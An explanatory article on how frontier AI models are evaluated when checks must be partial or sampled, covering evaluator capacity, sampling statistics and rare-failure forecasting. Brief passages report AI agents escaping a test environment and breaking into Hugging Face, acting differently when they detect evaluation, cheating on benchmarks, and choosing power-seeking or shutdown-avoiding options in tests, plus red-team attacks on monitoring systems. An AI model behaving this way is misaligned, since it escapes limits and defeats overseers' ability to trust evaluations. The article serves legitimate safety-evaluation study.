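# Partial and sampled verification of frontier AI models when evaluation capacity is limited

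## What evaluators check, and what limits them

Partial verification of a frontier AI model means judging the model, or its developer's claims about it, from incomplete checks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the developer is the company that trains it. The evaluator who does the checking may be a government institute, a nonprofit, an audit firm or a team inside the developer. Evaluators mainly look for abilities and behaviors that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or a tendency to work around human supervision. They cannot check everything, but companies and governments still want to rely on the findings, so it matters how far a check of one part supports a conclusion about the rest.

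### What an evaluation consists of

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the capability test, which measures what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks, often from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and counts the successes. Many tasks now call for an agent, meaning a model that works through a scaffold, the software that lets it browse the web, run programs and take many steps in a row. One attempt by one agent at one task is a rollout. A low score is evidence of low ability only if the evaluator has tried hard to bring the ability out, with good prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and enough computing budget. Evaluators call this work elicitation. The US nonprofit METR tests in this way whether models can finish long tasks unaided, exploit security vulnerabilities or acquire resources, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based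 nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Safeguard tests cover a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, the filters on its answers, and the systems that monitor it while it works. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, later spent three weeks on the equivalent system at OpenAI, with a similar outcome.

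Evaluators also test a model's conduct, checking whether it misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of their test runs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Conduct is hard to test because some models can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that evaluators have to work out how a model that knows someone is watching would behave when nobody is.

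An evaluator reviewing a developer's safety claims may never interact with the model. The developer writes an argument that the risk is acceptable, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports it. METR has reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk reports twice, in May and November 2026.

Any of these checks can produce a clean result, meaning that the evaluator reports no problem. Either no problem exists or the evaluator missed one. How often evaluators miss a problem depends on the check's sensitivity, which is the probability that it reports a problem when one is present.

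The organisations that do this work are few and mostly small. The UK has the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Outside government, CNBC (2026) lists a handful of independent groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as large accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture. Developers' own teams usually have the easiest access to the model but are the least independent of the company that wants to release it.

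### Exhaustive, partial, sampled and negotiated checks

Four terms describe how much a check covers and who decides its scope. An *exhaustive check* examines every item in a finite, listed set at full effort. A *partial check* leaves out some items, models, risks or evidence, or applies less than full effort. *Sampled verification* is a partial check in which the evaluator selects items by a known random rule, so that it can use statistics to draw conclusions about the rest. In *negotiated verification*, the evaluator and the party under examination agree on the scope, the access and the terms of publication. Negotiated verification can have any degree of coverage, since a developer might agree to a random sample of its records or to an inspection of every one.

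Running every task in a benchmark is an exhaustive check of the benchmark but only a partial check of the model. SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, consists of 50 real faults in software projects. Even if an agent attempts all 50 at full effort, the model could attempt any number of other repairs. The evaluator also cannot treat the 50 as a random sample of those repairs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that benchmark designers do not draw at random from all possible tasks in a field. They pick tasks that span a range of difficulty and have answers a scorer can verify. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the probability of selecting any particular task is unknown, so no formula can convert the score on the 50 tasks into a success rate on the rest.

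A hand-picked set of prompts fails the definition of sampling for the same reason. Suppose a biologist writes 200 questions that she expects to draw dangerous advice out of a model. Her questions may well find a failure sooner than random ones would, because they target suspected weaknesses. But if all 200 answers are harmless, she still can't estimate how often the model would fail on questions she did not write. If she had instead drawn 200 conversations at random from a log of 100,000, she could have calculated an upper limit on the share of bad answers in that log. The limit would apply only to that log, because next year's users may ask for other things.

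The last case is a review of documents selected by the developer, which has an interest in the outcome. Even a reviewer who reads every page sees only part of the evidence and does not know why the rest is missing. An unfavourable test result could be absent because it never existed, because someone judged it irrelevant, or because someone preferred to leave it out, and reading the documents more carefully will not show which. The reviewer needs an index of everything the developer holds and the right to choose from it.

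Real agreements tend to fall between these cases. In November 2026 OpenAI signed contracts with four outside assessors. According to the outline of Apollo Research's part, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six works inside the company for four months and assesses four stated claims. One is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions. The material includes selected models, relevant training data, and conversations with OpenAI's researchers. The check is deep but partial, with negotiated terms, and its coverage depends on who selects the material.

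### Why no check of behaviour can be exhaustive

Evaluators cannot exhaustively check a general model's behaviour because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), there are 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, possible prompts of just 20 tokens. An evaluator that tried a billion a second for a billion years would get through roughly 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Nearly all the possible prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list. Real inputs are also much longer. Kapoor and colleagues note that agents often consume hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single rollout.

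A model's behaviour also depends on more than the prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. A new scaffold can give the model abilities it lacked under the old one, and live websites change between runs. Evaluators have no mathematical proof of how a frontier model behaves across all inputs, which would remove the need to list them. In TIME's 2024 article *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said researchers were "just playing with a tiny bit on the surface".

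Evaluators often leave gaps even when the list of things to test is finite. By October 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), started by Kapoor and colleagues, contained 29,923 rollouts covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses these data, reports that only nine of the models appear on every benchmark. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

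Exhaustive checks are useful when an evaluator can examine every item on a list that people made, such as the documents in an index, the clauses of a safety policy, or the models a developer released in a year. The conclusions apply only to the items on that list.

### Money, time, access and staff

Evaluation capacity is the staff time, computing budget, calendar time and access that an evaluator has for checks. The best public figures are for computing budget. HAL's first large sweep ran 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per rollout. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through its selection of HAL benchmarks at roughly $800.

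Averages like this understate the cost of testing a frontier model because they include cheap models. In the 2025 sweep, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, collected the cost of a single full run on a range of benchmarks.

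| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Most of these prices are for one attempt, and repeated runs multiply them. They are large for a university group but small for a government institute, and far below the $50 million to $100 million that the same article gives as the cost of training a frontier model. But HAL tests coding, science, web navigation and customer service, and its founders left cybersecurity out of the first version. Tests of dangerous skills can cost far more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp,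 told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy knowledge of the vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with foreign governments.

Calendar time is a separate limit. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The testers are anonymous and Axios doesn't say how many there are, so the report shows that this happens but not how common it is. Money can make up for some of the lost time. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for a benchmark from potentially weeks to hours by running its tasks across hundreds of virtual machines instead of one after another. Extra machines save much less time when an expert has to devise a new test or interpret a strange result.

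Restricted access can cancel even the gain from extra machines. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can send, and they reach the cap before they can run a large evaluation. Chan attributes the short windows, the restricted connections and the cost of benchmarks to the fact that developers give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations but has received access and tokens from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research* page.

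Of the limits on evaluators, a shortage of expert staff may be the slowest to ease with more money. METR, for example, had 20 employees when TIME visited in 2024, and CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions that year. In its November 2025 progress report, METR said that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. It then raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but in October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Barnes has said that the shortage is one of talent, not money, and Business Standard reports that METR advertised salaries as high as $503,000.

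Governments compete for the same people but can offer less. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, describes the UK's AI Security Institute as the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. Another £120 million followed in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. That would pay about 20 people at METR's top advertised salary, with no money left for other expenses. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill before Congress would double this to $20 million, and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

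Estimates of the funding gap between the UK and US institutes vary with the figures used. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the US centre. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, puts the UK budget at about eight times the US one and reports that the US centre has no permanent leader.

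Esposito and Zhang argue that the shortage of experts will get worse as AI models improve. Once models solve the easy items in a benchmark, only the hardest items still distinguish frontier models, and few people can write them. In their formal model, the cost of a useful new item rises at an increasing rate as AI models become more capable. They assume this increasing rate, so their formal model is not evidence for it, though METR's difficulty in hiring lends it some support.

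### The demand for checks

New models are arriving faster, and evaluators now do much more than test them before release. METR's list of publications from March to early November 2026 includes two evaluations of unreleased models, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the two attacks on monitoring systems. In August, two METR employees and a contractor also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring independent evaluators into their companies, which adds long postings to evaluators' shorter jobs.

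Legislation is a newer source of work for evaluators. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires outside audits. The act's most demanding duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

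This kind of audit reviews compliance, and the auditor need not run any new tests on a model. It will still draw on the small pool of people described above, because the act requires auditors with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Few companies exceed the thresholds, so the burden from Illinois alone is modest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audit. CNBC reports that California's governor has since signed two further bills, one to set up a framework for independent verification organisations and one to create a state register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also provide for independent verification organisations.

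The charity Founders Pledge claims that the EU's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so. It makes this claim while raising money for groups that would help the office, so the claim warrants some caution.

Demand for evaluations can bring more evaluators into the field. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the federal bill, expects an "influx of capital" into the field, and the evaluation company Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Illinois has given auditors more than a year to prepare. If hiring still lags, evaluators will face overload, meaning that they will be asked to do more checks than they can complete at their normal depth before the deadlines.

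### An invented evaluator

There is no public data on how many dangerous models real evaluators miss, so the arithmetic here uses an invented evaluator. Developers send it 12 models a year. Three of them have a hidden hazardous capability, but the evaluator does not know which three. Its staff can supply 60 evaluator-weeks a year, where an evaluator-week is one person's work for one week. A full study of one model takes 15 evaluator-weeks and, if the model has a hazardous capability, finds it 90% of the time. For simplicity, a study never reports a hazard that is absent.

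Fifteen evaluator-weeks is reasonable for a full study, given that Apollo's team of six will put in roughly 100 person-weeks at OpenAI over four months. Full studies of all 12 models would take 180 evaluator-weeks, three times what the evaluator has, and could still miss hazards. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all three hazards is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The detection probability, which is the chance that the whole scheme finds at least one hazard, would be 99.9%.

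With 60 weeks, the evaluator can either study four models fully and leave eight unexamined, or give each of the 12 models five weeks and accept a sensitivity below 90%.

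## What a clean sample shows about rare failures

Suppose the invented evaluator fully studies four of its 12 models, chosen at random. Of the 495 possible selections, 126 contain only models from the nine harmless ones. The chance of picking no hazardous model is therefore 126/495, or about 25%, and the chance of picking at least one is about 75%. A full study misses a hazard one time in ten, which lowers the probability of detecting at least one to about 69%. The same method applies to test answers, conversation logs and other lists too long to check in full.

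### Drawing from a finite list

Say a list of N items contains d faulty ones, and the evaluator draws n different items at random. The number of possible samples is C(N, n), the number of ways to choose n things from N. The number of samples without a faulty item is C(N − d, n). If the evaluator recognises every faulty item it draws, then:

Detection probability = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

A simpler formula works when the sample is small relative to the list. Each draw then has a probability of about 1 − d/N of producing a sound item, almost regardless of the other draws, so the detection probability is close to 1 − (1 − d/N)<sup>n</sup>.

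The biologist draws 200 conversations from a log of 100,000. If 100 conversations in the log contain dangerous advice, her chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%, so her sample will probably be clean.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the actual contents of its containers. *Statistics applied to safeguards* notes that practical constraints usually prevent them from checking the whole inventory, so they check a sample and infer the state of the rest.

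IAEA (1982), in *Safeguards Technical Manual Part F*, starts from the result the inspectors want. The planner decides what chance of missing the problem is acceptable, calls it β, and then works out n. Each faulty item has a probability of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. If d is small compared with N, the chance that all d of them stay out is about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives:

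n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

The planner still needs a value for d. The IAEA manual assumes that someone is removing material and falsifying the records of as few items as possible to hide it. So d is the amount worth stealing divided by the amount in each item. In one worked example, a plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium in each, and a thief who wants 1,500 kg must falsify 75 of them. With β at 5%, the inspectors need to check 470 items, about 4% of the stock. In another, a plant holds 360 items with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each, and a thief who wants 8 kg must falsify about 21. The inspectors then need to check 48 items, or 13%.

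The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary when d is not small compared with N. The manual also gives a more accurate approximation, n ≈ ½(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)(2N − d + 1), which reduces the sample from 48 items to 46.

Applied to the biologist's log of 100,000 conversations, with β at 5%, the simple formula gives these sample sizes:

| Bad conversations in the log | Share of the log | Conversations to draw |
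|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,952 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,887 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

The sample size depends mainly on the share of bad conversations and very little on the length of the log. If 0.1% of conversations were bad, a reviewer would need to draw 2,996 from a log of 10 million, only 44 more than from a log of 100,000. But if even one bad conversation matters, the reviewer has to read nearly the whole log.

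The IAEA manual shows that spreading a theft over several stores does not make it harder to detect. Inspectors choose each store's sample so that, if the whole amount were taken from that store, the chance of missing the theft would be β. If the thief takes only a fraction f of the amount from a store, the chance of missing it there rises to β<sup>f</sup>. The fractions add up to 1, so the chance of missing the theft in every store is still β. The manual's example is a plant with seven stores and 67,730 items, of which inspectors check 994. For three different ways of splitting the theft, the chance of missing it in every store is between 4.3% and 4.9%. An evaluator can get the same protection for a log divided by language or subject by drawing the same fraction from every part.

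The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the "significant quantities" that inspectors currently use, each roughly enough for one nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. IAEA planners choose the required detection probability for each state when they design its safeguards approach, and the glossary sets no single value for all cases. To illustrate how intensive one activity might be, the glossary gives the example of checking fresh fuel with a 50% probability of detecting gross defects. A figure this low can be acceptable for one activity among several, since two independent checks at 50% would find the problem 75% of the time.

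Inspectors can work out d from the amount of material a bomb requires. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of this significant quantity, so someone has to choose a threshold before the formula can be used. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, one correct answer could be enough, so the bottom row of the table applies. For a milder failure, such as an agent booking a flight with the wrong credit card, a developer might tolerate one case in 10,000.

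### The rule of three

Future uses of a model are not on any list, so the evaluator needs a version of the argument without N. Suppose each use fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the rule of three:

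If n independent trials show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed before testing. An evaluator who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put it at about 95%.

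After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number may be far lower or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. Similarly, the biologist's 200 clean conversations cannot rule out bad answers in about 1.5% of the log, or 1,500 conversations.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million clean trials. At the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid per rollout, 3 million agent runs would cost about $5.5 million. Single questions to a chatbot are much cheaper, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle there. A higher confidence level requires more trials, because a 99% bound is about 4.6/n.

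A sample with one failure is still useful. If that failure occurs in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%. Under the IAEA manual, a single defect counts as detection, because a plan that tolerates no defects needs the smallest sample. The manual does not specify what inspectors should do next. They might check every item in the store, return after the plant has corrected its records, or estimate how much material is missing.

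A developer that finds a failure will usually try to fix it. The evaluator then needs a fresh sample, because the developer has adjusted the model to the original 1,000 prompts and the rule of three no longer applies to a clean result on them.

### What the rule assumes

The trials must be a random sample of the uses the bound is meant to cover. The IAEA glossary gives the example of inspectors who sample only the large units in a group of large and small ones. Their result describes only the large units, so they must sample the small ones separately to learn about the whole group. Similarly, an evaluator who tests only short conversations can't apply the bound to long agent sessions. Random sampling is easiest from a log of real use. If nobody has used the model yet, the evaluator has to guess what people will ask, and statistical formulas can't correct for a wrong guess.

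The trials must also be independent, so that each one adds new evidence. Ten wordings of the same question are not ten independent trials, and neither are 500 prompts generated from one template. If the model handles the template safely, nearly all 500 responses will be clean, but the evaluator will have learned about only one kind of request.

The evaluator also has to recognise a failure when it happens. An expert can read every answer in a small test, but with a million trials the scorer is usually another model or a keyword search, and both miss some failures.

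Finally, the test conditions must match the conditions of use. A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), an extra tool or a weaker filter can change the failure rate, and so can evaluation awareness. The users matter too, because a rate of one failure in a million ordinary requests offers little protection if an attacker can find a request that causes the failure and send it repeatedly.

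### Correcting for missed failures and repeated prompts

Two of these assumptions have simple corrections. If the check has a sensitivity of s, the evaluator sees failures at a rate of p × s instead of p. The upper bound becomes 3/(n × s), as if the sample had n × s trials instead of n. For example, if an automatic scorer catches 80% of failures, 1,000 clean trials count as only 800, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.375%.

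*An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* also teaches safeguards trainees to distinguish the probability of selecting an item from the probability of identifying it as faulty. The IAEA manual handles weak instruments with two kinds of test. The cruder one can be as simple as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right. The planner might assume that tipping always reveals a container with more than half its material missing, and never reveals a smaller loss. A thief could then avoid detection by taking just under half from twice as many containers, so inspectors also measure some containers precisely. For the plutonium store with 360 items, the formula gives 48 quick tests and at least 25 precise measurements. An evaluator could likewise run a quick scorer on every answer and have experts read a smaller random sample for failures the scorer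 can't detect.

An evaluator can estimate s, the share of failures the scorer catches, by planting known failures among the answers and counting how many it flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, the best estimate of s is 90%, but with such a small test the true value could be as low as 80%. The planted failures also need to resemble the real ones. If the scorer cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and a larger sample does not help.

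Repeated runs of one prompt need a different correction. Let ρ be the correlation between runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if one run's outcome reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if all runs of a prompt end the same way. With k runs of each prompt, the total number of runs is worth roughly:

Total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If an evaluator runs 100 prompts 10 times each and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent trials. The upper bound is then 1.65% instead of 0.3%.

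To see why the loss is so large, suppose a few prompts fail in half of their runs and the rest never fail, a correlation of about 0.5. Ten runs will almost certainly expose a bad prompt, so a clean result is equivalent to checking 100 prompts and finding no bad ones. By the rule of three, up to 3% of all prompts could still be bad. Bad prompts fail half the time, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, close to the formula's 1.65%. The formula is only an approximation for a clean result because it comes from the variance of an average, but it is conservative for rare failures.

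The table shows what we can conclude from 1,000 clean runs under different assumptions. The last row assumes that the scorer makes the same mistake on every run of a given prompt.

| How the evaluator got 1,000 clean runs | Worth in independent trials | 95% upper bound | Possible failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, perfect scorer | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 prompts, scorer catches 80% | 800 | 0.375% | 37,500 |
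| 100 prompts run 10 times, perfect scorer | 182 | 1.65% | 165,000 |
| 100 prompts run 10 times, scorer catches 80% | 145 | 2.1% | 206,000 |

An evaluator who wants a bound on the overall failure rate should run many different prompts once each. Running one prompt repeatedly helps measure how often the model fails on that prompt.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A clean result does not show how likely each query was to produce a dangerous answer. One query might give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a billion, but a single attempt at each will probably give a harmless one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that a small test does not show. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

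One method is to measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then look at how this probability grows among the riskiest queries. Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10<sup>6</sup>, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1 in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep falling by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A developer that expects 100,000 such queries should then expect the worst of them to produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even if no query in the test produced it.

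Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. The straight line is right if that type is the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues support this choice with the fit to their data and an analogy to how regularly language models improve with more training. They did not test whether another type would fit better in each case. If the true tail is heavier than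 a Gumbel's, the forecast will be too low.

Their main experiment covered 19 hazardous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous information. The researchers mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of answers. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the true values for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the test instead of just the riskiest ten.

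The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors. A factor of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error with the ten riskiest queries | Error with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | about 47 times | about 235 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | about 6 times | about 4,500 times |
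| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | about 19 times | about 330 times |

A minority of very bad forecasts drives the average error up to a factor of 47. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. Larger tests helped, and the share rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

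A model can give the same instructions in many wordings, so testing for one particular sentence is narrow. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore generated at least 100 answers to each query and counted those containing a key term. They used only topics on which no query in a set of 100 succeeded more than half the time. They then forecast whether at least one query in a larger set would do so, and 75% of these forecasts were correct. This is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, though an answer can contain the key term and still be useless to an attacker.

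They also tested the method on behaviour that didn't involve an attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the test contained no system prompt that made the bad choice more likely than not, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. Developers would most need a forecast in these cases, but the method was only slightly better than the baseline. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does as an agent.

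The forecast can require many runs, since generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000. An evaluator who instead ran 100,000 different queries and saw no failures could use the rule of three to put the average failure rate below 0.003%, with no assumption about the tail. The forecast is useful when the evaluator can calculate elicitation probabilities directly, which requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to its words. It also helps when the planned use is too large for the evaluator to run enough trials.

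Jones and colleagues say their forecasts do not yet have error margins and depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest in the test. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model answers billions of queries a day. The queries in the test and the larger set came from the same source, so a forecast based on an old test would not account for a new kind of request that attackers invent after release. The tested models date from 2024, so an evaluator would have to check that the straight line fits a current model before relying on it.

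### The "verification tax"

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that better models are harder to audit because they make fewer errors. The paper, an April preprint by a single independent researcher, is about calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence.

Wang finds that if a model has an error rate ε and the evaluator has m questions with known answers, miscalibration about as large as ε becomes detectable only when m × ε reaches about 1. For a model that errs once in 1,000 questions, that means about 1,000 questions. The threshold is approximate because the proof rules out detection only below roughly 0.03/ε questions and guarantees it only above an unspecified multiple of 1/ε. Wang's simulations and tests on real models support the value of 1.

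To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts the answers into B groups by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. With few groups, each covers a wide range of confidence and hides the differences within it, which causes an error of up to L/B, where L is the maximum rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy can change. With many groups, each contains few answers, and random noise causes an error of about √(εB/m). The best number of groups makes these two errors equal, which leaves an error of about (Lε/m)<sup>1/3</sup>. Wang proves that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no method can do better in the worst case if the questions are drawn at random, though an auditor who can choose the questions does better.

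Because the error in a calibration estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, an evaluator needs eight times as many questions to halve it, compared with four times for an ordinary estimate of accuracy. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, the formula gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for calibration, against 0.6 points for accuracy, for a model with an error rate of 16% and L of about 1.4.

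Wang's broader claims need some caution. The paper reports that 65% of the rankings of three models on individual MMLU subjects are noise, but it compares differences in accuracy with the margin for calibration. In professional law, which has 1,534 questions, the best and worst models differ by 4 points. This is far below the calibration margin of 17.5 points, but above the accuracy margin of roughly 2.3 points given by the paper's own formula.

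The bounds are also worst cases. Every method will measure some pattern of miscalibration this badly, but the patterns in real models may be smoother and easier to measure.

The detection result also applies to dangerous behaviour, and it does not need Wang's proof. If m × ε is 1, the evaluator expects one failure in the sample and has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If m × ε is 3, the chance is 95%, which is the rule of three again. The cube-root result mostly does not apply, because the evaluator is estimating a single rate rather than a whole curve. That result would matter to an evaluator checking whether a monitoring system's risk scores are accurate, for example whether actions scored at 1% are harmful 1% of the time.

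Wang also shows that, in the worst case, an evaluator cannot measure calibration at all without known correct answers, because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could give identical answers with identical confidence. This problem applies to only some dangerous behaviours. An evaluator can confirm from the log that an agent deleted a file it was told to keep. But if a model gives instructions for making a toxin, a scorer without the relevant chemistry knowledge cannot tell whether they would work. For such failures, s may be close to zero however many answers the evaluator collects.

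## Testing with fewer items

An evaluator who only wants a model's score on a benchmark can often estimate it from a small fraction of the items. Earlier models have usually attempted the whole benchmark, and their results show that many items are redundant. If nearly every model that solves one problem also solves another, running both adds little. Researchers have used this redundancy to shorten some tests more than a hundredfold while keeping the average score, or the ranking of models, nearly unchanged. But safety claims usually concern a threshold or a rare event, and a shortened test can become useless for assessing those even when its average shows no visible change.

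### What one item is worth

Item response theory comes from standardised exams such as the SAT. It assigns each test-taker an ability θ. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. The probability of success is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above it succeeds 95% of the time. If a is 3, a model only one unit above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time.

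An item is informative if a small change in ability would noticeably change the result. P changes with θ at a rate of aP(1 − P), and a single pass-or-fail result has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the item's information:

Information = a²P(1 − P)

An item that the model passes half the time carries about five times as much information as one it passes 95% of the time.

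| Chance of success | Information if a = 1 | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

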